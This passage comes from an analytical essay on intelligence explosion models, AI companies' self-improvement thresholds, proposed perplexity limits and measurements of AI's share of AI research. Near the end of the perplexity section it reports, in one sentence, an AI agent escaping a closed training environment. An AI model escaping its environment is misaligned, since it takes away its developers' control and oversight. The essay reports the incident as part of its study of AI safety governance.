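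Tadepalli's own model splits research into many tasks that all have to get done. AI can improve by becoming able to do more of the tasks (capability) or by doing more work per chip on those it already does (efficiency). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do hold up research, however much work AI does on the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. Each kind of improvement has its own r, and the smaller one eventually sets the overall pace, so an explosion needs both to be above 1. This also means that AI never has to take over every task, as long as the human share shrinks quickly enough.

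The other doubtful assumption is that a constant λ can describe crowding among researchers, which implies that enough of them could achieve any speed of progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because somebody has to find, install and test the improvements, and some of those steps must wait for others. A project can usefully employ only a limited number of researchers at once, although better tools can raise the limit. If the limit rises as fast as the supply of AI researchers, it makes no difference. If it rises more slowly than the supply but faster than technology, the explosion is slower. If it only keeps pace with technology, automation raises the growth rate once and progress is exponential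 from then on.

Trammell's argument seems right for any given month, but it leaves open what happens over a decade. AI systems that do research can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so the limit may jump when they take over from human researchers. Almost nobody has studied how fast it would rise after that.

### A turn of the loop takes time

The waiting in Trammell's factory points to a bigger problem with the equation. In a continuous model, a gain made on Monday morning speeds up research that afternoon. In practice, an AI system's improvements to its successor have no effect until someone has trained the successor. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, August 2026) is mostly about the difference this delay makes.

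The p = 1.2 curve shows how large the difference is. Suppose one turn of the loop takes half a year. During each turn AI works at the speed set by the A it had at the beginning, and the improved AI starts work only when the turn is over:

new A = old A + ½ × (old A)^1.2

Starting from 1, A goes to 1.5, 2.3, 3.7, 6.1, 10.4, 18.8, 35.6 and then 72.0 after four years, when the smooth curve has reached 3,125. At year five, A is about 372 and the smooth curve is infinite.

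Part of the gap arises because growth compounds less often, just as interest compounded yearly earns less than interest compounded daily. Half-year steps also lower the four-year result from 55 to 26 when p is 1, and from 19 to 14 when p is 0.8. But those results fall by a factor of about 2 or less, while the result for the explosive curve falls by a factor of 43.

This curve still accelerates. A rises by 50 percent in the first turn and by 102 percent in the eighth, and it passes 100,000 during the fifteenth turn, about three years later than the smooth curve. But with steps of fixed length, A can never become infinite, because only ten turns fit into five years and each adds a finite amount.

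Ord turns this into a theorem. When improvement comes in separate turns, A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions both hold:

1. The generation times of all the turns, added together, come to a finite total.
2. A eventually rises above every level, if the number of turns is unlimited.

The proof is short. If the first condition fails, only finitely many turns fit in before any given date, and finitely many finite gains add up to a finite total. If the second fails, A has a ceiling that it cannot pass even after infinitely many turns. If both hold, A passes any given level after finitely many turns, and all the turns are over by the date that the first condition supplies, so A has passed every level by then.

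To meet the first condition, generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough that their total is finite. If the first generation takes six months and each later one is 10 percent shorter than the one before, infinitely many generations fit into 60 months. If each generation instead takes six months divided by its number in the sequence (six months, then three, then two, then one and a half), the total grows without limit. There are then about 12,000 generations in the first five years and about 270 million in the first ten, but the number in any finite period is still finite.

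Doing well on one condition does not make up for failing the other. Ord compares two loops. In the first, every turn multiplies A by 2^A, an enormous improvement, but there is no singularity because generation times shrink slightly too slowly. In the second, turn number n adds only 1/n to A, but A still reaches infinity in finite time because generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01.

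A singularity therefore depends almost entirely on how short the turns become. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, points out that larger gains in one generation do not necessarily shorten the next, and that checking improvements may take more resources over time. Doubling times can also mislead. In the half-year example, the eighth turn more than doubles A and later turns multiply it by even more, so the doubling time falls towards zero even though the generation time stays the same.

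Ord's result also shows why rising growth rates are weak evidence of an approaching singularity. If some measure of AI grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the third, and so on, it would eventually outgrow any exponential but never become infinite. Measurements over a limited range can't show whether a singularity is coming either, because the conditions for one concern every future turn.

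Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a continuous model in which new ideas help with research only after a fixed delay. Any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity, but growth is still very fast. With a delay of three months and an r of 1.386, the number of digits in A eventually doubles about every six months, which would take A from a thousand to a million and then to a trillion within about a year.

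This proof applies only when all the feedback is delayed, but some of AI's feedback is nearly instant. An AI agent can take just seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the software that surrounds the model and gives it tools. Ord argues that such quick loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, and would soon run out of improvements if the model itself stayed the same. This is a judgement he hasn't proved, but it is hard to imagine an agent achieving infinite growth by rewriting its scaffold alone.

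### Three loops with different generation times

The generation time differs widely among the three loops that Davidson and colleagues distinguish. The last column of the table gives what they call very rough estimates of how much each loop could multiply effective compute (computing power adjusted for software efficiency) before approaching physical limits.

| Loop | What AI does in it | What each turn waits for | Generation time | Room for growth |
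|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves training methods, data and the tools around models | Training a new model | About three months, less for later refinements | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML | Fitting new technology into factories and printing a stock of chips | Many months | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories, with robots, from the mine upwards | Building factories | Years | About a hundred-thousandfold with energy captured on Earth |

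The shorter a loop's generation time, the less each turn has to raise A for the same total growth. A loop that takes three months gets twenty turns in five years, so it can raise A a millionfold by doubling it each turn. A loop that takes a year gets only five turns, and each would have to multiply A by 16. A loop that takes five years would have to achieve the whole gain in one turn.

The slow loops have the advantage of being less affected by ideas getting harder to find. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories without any new ideas, so p is already near 1 for the production loop, as long as materials do not run short. Any improvement in the robots raises it further. Software does not start with this advantage, because a second copy of an algorithm adds nothing.

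Davidson and colleagues combine the loops into three kinds of explosion. A software explosion needs only the first loop, an "AI-technology" explosion needs software and chip design, and a "full-stack" explosion needs all three. These could follow one another with pauses in between. In one scenario they find plausible, a software explosion multiplies effective compute a thousandfold, slows down, and gives way to a longer and initially slower rise that depends on chips and factories. During the pause, an observer could reasonably conclude that the explosion was over, even though more growth would follow.

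The feedback loops can also speed each other up. Better algorithms make training runs faster, and better AI may find quicker ways to build a factory. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a financial feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In one simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating only 5 percent of the work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years.

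But Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. If they stop falling, he expects progress to go through four phases. It starts out exponential, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the research and generations get shorter, growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generations are about as short as they can be, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, provided each generation still improves A by the same percentage. Finally, A levels off as it approaches some ceiling. In this account, the explosion is the second phase, which ends well before AI stops improving.

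### Why nobody expects a literal infinity

In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted an explosive growth curve to two thousand years of world population data. Li and colleagues recount that the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and population did not follow the curve.

The fit was reasonable. For most of history, the growth rate of the human population rose roughly in proportion to the population's size, which is the case p = 2. Then, in the 1960s, the growth rate peaked and began to fall. An explosive curve can describe a process well for centuries and still be useless near the date at which the curve goes to infinity.

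The people who apply such curves to AI do not expect progress to become infinite. According to Li and colleagues, the Chan paper treats infinite progress in finite time as the point where its model breaks down, which is also Ord's view. Even Kurzweil doubted that one could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

The physical limits explain why little is lost by giving up the infinity. The smooth p = 1.2 curve reaches a trillionfold increase, the rough limit for software, about one week before the five years are up. By then A is doubling about once a day, which, by a coincidence of the numbers chosen, is also roughly the fastest pace that Davidson and colleagues consider conceivable. If growth stopped there, the model would have predicted the trillionfold increase correctly and been wrong only about the last week. More probably, growth would stop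 much earlier because of limits in training data, chips, or what neural networks can do.

The date of the supposed infinity is even less reliable than the shape of the curve. Li and colleagues replaced smooth progress with improvements that arrive at random moments. Whether an explosion happens still depends only on r, but its timing becomes a range of possible dates. With the Chan estimates and a starting pace of about one doubling every 4.5 months, the smooth model reaches infinity after about 17 months. If progress instead comes in randomly timed doublings, the middle 90 percent of cases runs from 10 to 32 months. Li and colleagues present these figures as illustrations of the mathematics, not as forecasts. The calculations leave out deployment delays, which would remove the singularity altogether.

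### Which curves deserve the word

Curves with p below 1 do not count as explosions, though they may look like them. Eth and Davidson work out a case in which AI takes over research completely, software at first doubles in a month, and r is 0.7. Each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the last, so this is not an explosion, yet software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. With an r of 3, the next doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and only whether the doubling times lengthen or shorten would distinguish the two cases.

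Steady exponential growth does not qualify either. It can be very fast, but each doubling takes as long as the last, so better AI is not shortening the time to the next one. Growing budgets alone could produce this pattern.

The remaining candidate is growth faster than exponential. Requiring it to head for infinity as well would give absurd results. Suppose that in Ord's second loop, where each turn adds 1/n, the first turn takes a year and A starts at 1. The loop reaches a singularity after about a hundred years, but seven months before then A is only a little above 500, whereas growth of 10 percent a year would have brought it to about 14,000. The half-year version of p = 1.2 would not qualify, because it has no singularity, yet it passes 100,000 in its eighth year.

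Tadepalli's definition doesn't require growth to reach infinity, but it may still be too strict. It requires the percentage growth rate to rise by at least some constant percentage for every percent added to A, with computing power and human labour fixed. In Tadepalli's model, every curve that meets this definition reaches infinity anyway. But the definition excludes the curves between exponential and singular, where the growth rate rises forever in smaller and smaller proportions. Ord considers these the most likely form of very fast growth, and they fit Good's idea because each generation still speeds up the next.

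The better rule is that an explosion is under way when the percentage growth rate of AI capabilities keeps rising even though computing power and human effort stay the same. The rise must also be large, or a change from 2 to 3 percent a year would count. A usable threshold comes from a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*: technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in less than five years because AI does most of the research. "Faster" has to refer to the percentage rate, because on the ordinary exponential curve above, the yearly gain grows tenfold in a little over two years.

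The five-year limit is arbitrary, as any limit would be. The smooth p = 1.2 curve just meets it, because its growth rate reaches ten times the original in four and a half years. The version in half-year steps misses it, taking about seven and a half years, but the difference would probably matter little to people living through it.

Some alarming possibilities would not count as an explosion under any definition here. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, progress would follow the same curve as before, compressed into a tenth of the time. People would still have to cope with a decade of AI progress every year.

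## Thresholds that AI companies and governments have set

Preparations for an intelligence explosion would have to start long before a tenfold speed-up. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that sets an earlier threshold, a result in AI research that would require the company to act.

### The three frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can improve itself recursively. A model would show this by working as a superhuman research scientist, or by delivering a generation's worth of improvement, such as from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several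 months.

At the High level, OpenAI has to protect the model better against theft, and at Critical it has to halt development until it has worked out which safeguards would be good enough. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, treated self-improvement as part of a broader category called model autonomy, but the April 2025 revision made it a separate category. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the revision also stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk, so only the two upper levels count.

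OpenAI judged in August 2025 that GPT-5 was below its High threshold for self-improvement, but its models have improved considerably since then. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now says that they help researchers turn ideas into working results but do not yet drive a research programme, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). That seems to describe a good research engineer, which would meet the High threshold but fall well short of Critical. Outsiders have had little chance to check. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 safety document that no external group had evaluated. It also objects that OpenAI never defines "superhuman research scientist".

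Anthropic has changed the trigger in its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) more often. Early versions tested for autonomy with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In March 2025 Anthropic set two levels for AI research. A model would reach the lower level by fully automating entry-level research work, and the upper level by dramatically accelerating progress. If a model reached the lower level, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

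On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but said that it was getting harder to be confident and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The threshold for AI research is now met if AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April, after readers found this ambiguous, Anthropic explained that this means doubling the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. Making researchers twice as productive would not be enough, since their experiments may still have to wait for chips.

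Anthropic's new policy relies on regular Risk Reports and published safety goals. The April update clarified that the company may pause development even where the policy doesn't require it. That is a weaker commitment than OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level, although that level is much further away.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, which covers the period up to 15 July, Anthropic publicly said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less certain. The company's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its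 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels for machine learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level once its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google research team that improves AI, at about the same total cost. At either level, Google DeepMind calls for stronger security and a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable). It calls for the safety case before large-scale internal use as well as before a public launch, which makes sense because a model can do AI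 research without being released.

Google DeepMind has used RE-Bench, a set of machine learning engineering problems that human experts have also attempted, to check whether its models have reached these levels. In 2025 the company found that Gemini 2.5 had reached neither. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, which suggests it doesn't think its models have since reached the acceleration level.

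### Naming a worker or naming a speed

Some thresholds are defined by a type of worker that AI would have to replace or match, and others by an amount of progress within a given time.

| Company | Triggers that name a worker | Triggers that name a speed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: a mid-career research engineer to assist every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research scientist | Critical: a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months |
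| Anthropic | Until February 2026: entry-level AI research work, fully automated | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year |
| Google DeepMind | Any team of its AI researchers, fully automated at similar cost | Progress substantially faster than the historical rate |

A worker trigger can give early warning because a company can test a model before it has changed anything. But a lasting test is hard to find. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests have saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to distinguish a good research assistant from a replacement for a researcher. A company can then argue indefinitely about what the job consists of.

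Speed triggers avoid that argument because they are based on results. But they can be met only after progress has sped up, and Google DeepMind's "substantially" leaves the company to decide how much is enough. OpenAI's factor of five is precise, but a fourfold speed-up from AI would never meet it, even if it lasted for years.

The worker triggers resemble the autonomy test but are easier to meet, since even a fully automated research team could be working on problems that a person chose. The speed triggers are close to the acceleration test. Nothing in the table corresponds to the self-sustaining test. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, came closest. Its upper level mentioned that full automation might lead to hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity at a finite date. Later versions dropped the phrase.

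### Working out "two years of progress in one"

Suppose a company scores its best internal model on a capability scale every two months. In the reference period the score rose by 10 points a year, so two years of progress is 20 points. On 1 January, help from AI doubles the pace. On a literal reading of the trigger, the company meets it on 31 December, when the score has risen by 20 points in a full year.

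The company could try to find out sooner by fitting a line through the scores, but scores are noisy. If each is typically off by 2 points, then after six months, with four scores, the 95 percent confidence interval for the new pace runs from about 1 to 3 times the old one, so the company can't rule out that nothing has changed. After a year it has seven scores, and the interval has narrowed to between 1.6 and 2.4 times. The company then knows that progress has sped up, but not whether it has crossed the threshold. If the true factor is exactly 2, more data will never resolve this, so the company has to decide beforehand whether to compare the threshold with the central estimate or with the lower end of the interval.

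METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, which is that scores on Anthropic's own capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The result came out in November 2026, about a year after the faster period began. If a new model takes about three months to train, as Davidson and colleagues estimate, that is enough time for four turns of the feedback loop.

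Whether 1.9 means that Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends partly on the baseline. The policy refers to progress between 2018 and 2024, but METR's comparison starts in March 2024. If progress from then until October 2025 was just 6 percent faster than in the policy's reference years, a pace 1.9 times as fast would be more than twice the pace of those years. To check this, the company would need comparable scores for models going back to 2018, which are hard to get because those models would get almost nothing right on today's tests.

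The second is the cause of the acceleration, because the threshold is met only if AI itself doubles the rate of progress. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Since the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have added 0.72, bringing it to about 1.7. By that estimate, Anthropic is still below the threshold, and the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old one for AI's 80 percent share of the increase to meet it. A company would need records of its computing power and staff over the whole period, and of which improvements it would have missed without AI, to make this calculation with any confidence.

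It would also have to include models that it never releases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are consistent with progress having jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, but that the internal models rule this out. Even with internal models included, a general index can miss important gains. In a commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz describes an internal Anthropic model that was only about a month's progress ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on the index, but scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, on a test of how well a model could stand in for the company's researchers.

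With this much room for interpretation, informed readers disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that it "looks like" the company already has. The evidence suggests that Anthropic is so close to the threshold that the answer depends on how its terms are defined. A company that wanted its threshold to work as an alarm would act at that point rather than wait for a better estimate.

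### A limit on perplexity

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of threshold, which all the leading companies would share. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which it calls the "closest approximation of model IQ".

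Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in fragments called tokens, and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave the token that actually follows a probability of 50 percent, its loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. A probability of 90 percent would have meant a loss of only 0.11. The average over a long text is the model's loss, and

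perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as somebody choosing between two equally likely options.

A week earlier, Pachocki had published OpenAI's own loss figures, measured on internal code that the company keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. That is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1, so a small change in loss can accompany a very large change in what a model can do. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants companies to stop at an agreed limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

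With this measure, a company wouldn't have to wait a year to see a trend. It knows a model's loss as soon as the first stage of training ends, and can predict it fairly well before then. Pachocki also sees it as an advantage that the measure applies however much of the development AI has done. It would therefore limit capability, restraining a company run entirely by people as much as one whose models build their successors.

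Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures, but saw serious drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. The main one is that loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards the model for good answers and teaches it to solve problems. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning.

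A limit on loss could therefore push companies to put more into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous path. Companies could also look for better training methods while they waited, and then advance faster once the limit rose.

Comparing companies is harder still, because each measures loss on its own code. Even on the same text, the scores would depend on how each model divides it into tokens. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.8. A model that splits the word into two tokens has a loss of 0.9 per token, while one that splits it into three has a loss of 0.6 and looks much more capable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic closer to any limit. Measuring loss per character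 would correct for the difference in tokens. To correct for the difference in code, somebody outside the companies would have to hold a common test text that none of them had trained on.

The proposal doesn't name such an outsider. As Constantin observes, Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In reply, Kaplan does suggest evaluators who work inside the companies, as well as independent testers. OpenAI showed that it can stop when it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September. But it did so in response to an accident, the escape of an AI agent from a closed training environment, and not because a threshold had been reached.

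### What companies have to disclose

The law requires much less than the frameworks promise, and its numerical thresholds are about the size of models. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, when they launch a new model, explain how they assessed the risk of catastrophe. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. This provision comes closest to covering automated AI research, because that research happens inside the company. But it doesn't require a company to report how much of its research AI does or how fast its models are improving, and the summaries go to officials, not the public.

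The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models are trained with more than 10^25 operations. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the factors to consider in assessing a model's risks, and companies report the results to the EU's AI Office. The code sets no level of automation at which a company must stop or tell anyone.

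OpenAI (2026) wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. The framework has risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control, but no separate tier for self-improvement. The detailed triggers for self-improvement remain in OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework. OpenAI describes that policy as going beyond what the law requires, and a company can change a voluntary policy whenever it likes.

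Most of what the public knows about automated AI research therefore comes from companies that chose to publish it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. The first and third are the inputs needed for the calculation above. Anthropic has published its own figures, and it plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its internal risk teams have.

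Voluntary disclosure has limits, though. Anthropic let METR see a great deal, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a company sped up its research would also show others how to do it. A regulator could read such an account without publishing it. Mowshowitz would like Congress to subpoena the full version of METR's assessment now.

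## How much of AI development AI now does

Anthropic and OpenAI both published detailed figures in 2026 on how they use AI in their own research. The figures are easy to misread because most of them measure how much work AI does, whereas the autonomy test is whether AI does the work without human direction. An AI system could write all of a company's code and still fail that test if people made every decision.

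### The four rungs

Toner and colleagues arrange the work of AI development as a ladder, roughly from the easiest tasks to automate to the hardest:

1. Engineering: writing and debugging code, making it run faster, managing clusters of chips, designing hardware.
2. Running experiments: setting them up, gathering the data and analysing it.
3. Generating ideas: proposing experiments and working out what the results mean.
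4. Strategy: setting a direction, choosing priorities and coordinating whole research campaigns.

Research engineers mostly work on the lower two rungs and research scientists on the upper two. The order is only rough, since designing a large software system can take more skill than running a simple experiment.

In January 2026 Toner and colleagues knew of several benchmarks for engineering, a few for experiments, and none for ideas or strategy. This gap matters because AI can't take over the whole process until it reaches the top rung, and good evidence that it is getting there may arrive only shortly before it does. As a partial remedy, they suggest measuring how long AI takes to get from the first rung to the second and third, which would give some idea of when it will reach the fourth.

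Benchmarks measure what AI can do in a test. Toner and colleagues propose watching for seven signs inside the companies to find out what AI does at work. The last column gives the workshop's rating of each sign.

| Sign | What would point to more automation | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending | More computing power goes to experiments that AI designed | None |
| Hiring | The company lays off entry-level research engineers and hires research scientists | None |
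| Delegated tasks | AI gets larger tasks, people step in less often, and AI would deserve first authorship of more improvements | Especially valuable |
| Work left to people | Researchers stop running into new kinds of work that only they can do | None |
| Unreleased models | The company keeps its best model to itself for longer | Easy to collect |
| Pace of research | The computing power needed to reach a given training loss falls faster | Valuable and easy |
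| Researchers' impressions | Researchers describe fewer steps that need them | Valuable and easy |

All seven signs lag, because they record what companies already do. Benchmarks and broader measures of ability lead, because AI has to be able to do a task before anyone relies on it. The broader measures include the length of task that AI can complete, how well it handles messy, poorly specified tasks, and whether it can learn on the job. Hiring may lag the most, because if AI took over the work quickly, companies could sideline their researchers well before changing whom they employ. Spending probably lags the least, because managers set budgets according to what they expect AI to do next.

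### Engineering at Anthropic

Anthropic has given the fullest public account of AI's role in writing code, the lowest level of AI development work. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80 percent figure counts only production lines that Anthropic could trace to Claude. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more, including scripts and experimental code. Anthropic calls the lower figure conservative because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and because people did not type all of the remaining code.

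Engineers also merge more code than they used to. The number of lines merged per engineer per day stayed constant between 2021 and 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code itself instead of suggesting lines for an engineer to paste. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Neither figure shows how much people directed the work. Anthropic's data on coding sessions are a better guide, because a session counts as a success only if Claude Code clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up from 26 percent six months earlier. In one case, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude the problem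 and access to the cluster, with very little explanation, and Claude chose the method. In about two hours, it found the obscure debugging setting that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days.

Anthropic also gives every new model an exercise that belongs on the second rung. The model repeatedly edits and times code that trains a small AI system, trying to make it run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold result as a speed-up of real training, because it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. The comparisons between models and with a person are sound, but people set the goal and the scoring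 method. Anthropic has separately tested whether Claude can choose a good next step for itself.

### OpenAI's agents and the people who steer them

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the total time people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and the top tenth by usage used more than $7,000 worth.

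Total running time doesn't measure how much agents accomplish, because eight hours spent on a dead end count as much as eight hours spent rescuing a training run. OpenAI's figures on how often people had to steer agents are more useful for the autonomy test. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that agents completed successfully, more than half needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI nevertheless considers that it has met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system fails the autonomy test by definition because it depends on human direction.

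OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by kind of work. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and by August technical help and the monitoring of training runs had grown notably. High-level planning was still a very small share. That fits the idea that AI takes over lower-level work first, but OpenAI measured output in tokens, which understates planning because a decision to drop a project may take one sentence, while the project's code could take ten thousand lines.

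Some of OpenAI's best evidence is a drop in researchers' requests to colleagues for technical help, which can be observed without asking anyone to estimate their own productivity. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical support also declined, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel where people answer them. This small piece of engineering work has largely passed from people to AI.

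At both companies, AI does much of the work on the lower two rungs, while people choose the goals and often correct its course. Google DeepMind has also found that most of its code changes still need people.

### From 1 percent to 26 percent

The Chan paper, which came out of a University of Cambridge programme in September 2026, includes another figure, which seems to measure autonomy directly. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) describes it as the share of research and development work that AI did with only light human supervision, and reports that it rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

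The figure covers only Anthropic, which published it as a snapshot of its own research alongside proposals for what companies should disclose. Chan and colleagues attribute the figure to Anthropic, so their paper does not provide an independent measurement. Jack Clark is one of the paper's co-authors, although he and the others wrote in a personal capacity.

Stan's "light human supervision" is a paraphrase of Chan and colleagues' "high-level supervision", which could easily mean something different. Narayanan points out that the line that has risen on Anthropic's chart is "Automation Level 4", and that the line for Level 5 is still at zero. He finds it a bit unclear what Level 5 would look like, but takes it to mean full autonomy on a task, not AI that builds its own successor. If that is right, even 100 percent at Level 5 would not pass the autonomy test, because somebody would still have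 to choose the tasks. Neither "light" nor "high-level" specifies how often a person may step in before the supervision no longer qualifies. Companies could settle that by counting interventions per task, as OpenAI has begun to do.

Estimates of AI's contribution depend heavily on wording. In a survey published in December 2025, most Anthropic employees said they could "fully delegate" up to 20 percent of their work to Claude. Three months later, AI was doing 1 percent of the company's research and development at Level 4. The figures differ because employees described what they felt able to hand over, whereas Anthropic's newer measure is narrower.

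AI's share of the work can also rise without people doing any less. Suppose a company does 100 units of research work, of which AI does 1. The company then finds 34 more units that are worth doing only because AI makes them cheap, and AI does them all. AI now does 35 of 134 units, or 26 percent, while people still do 99. Some of the rise at Anthropic must surely come from work that people used to do. But to interpret the figure, a reader would need to know how much of the work is new, and whether a unit means an hour, a task or something weighted by importance.

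I would still take the direction seriously, 

since a company that applies one definition throughout and sees the share go from 1 to 26 percent in five months has almost certainly changed how it works.

### Whether AI makes developers faster

METR's randomised trial from the first half of 2025 gave a very different impression, but it is now out of date. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The tasks with AI took 19 percent longer, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. On average, the developers misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points, which implies they believed AI was saving them roughly a fifth of their time.

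We can't infer from the slowdown how the tools of late 2026 perform, but the misjudgement is probably still relevant because it has more to do with people than with any particular model.

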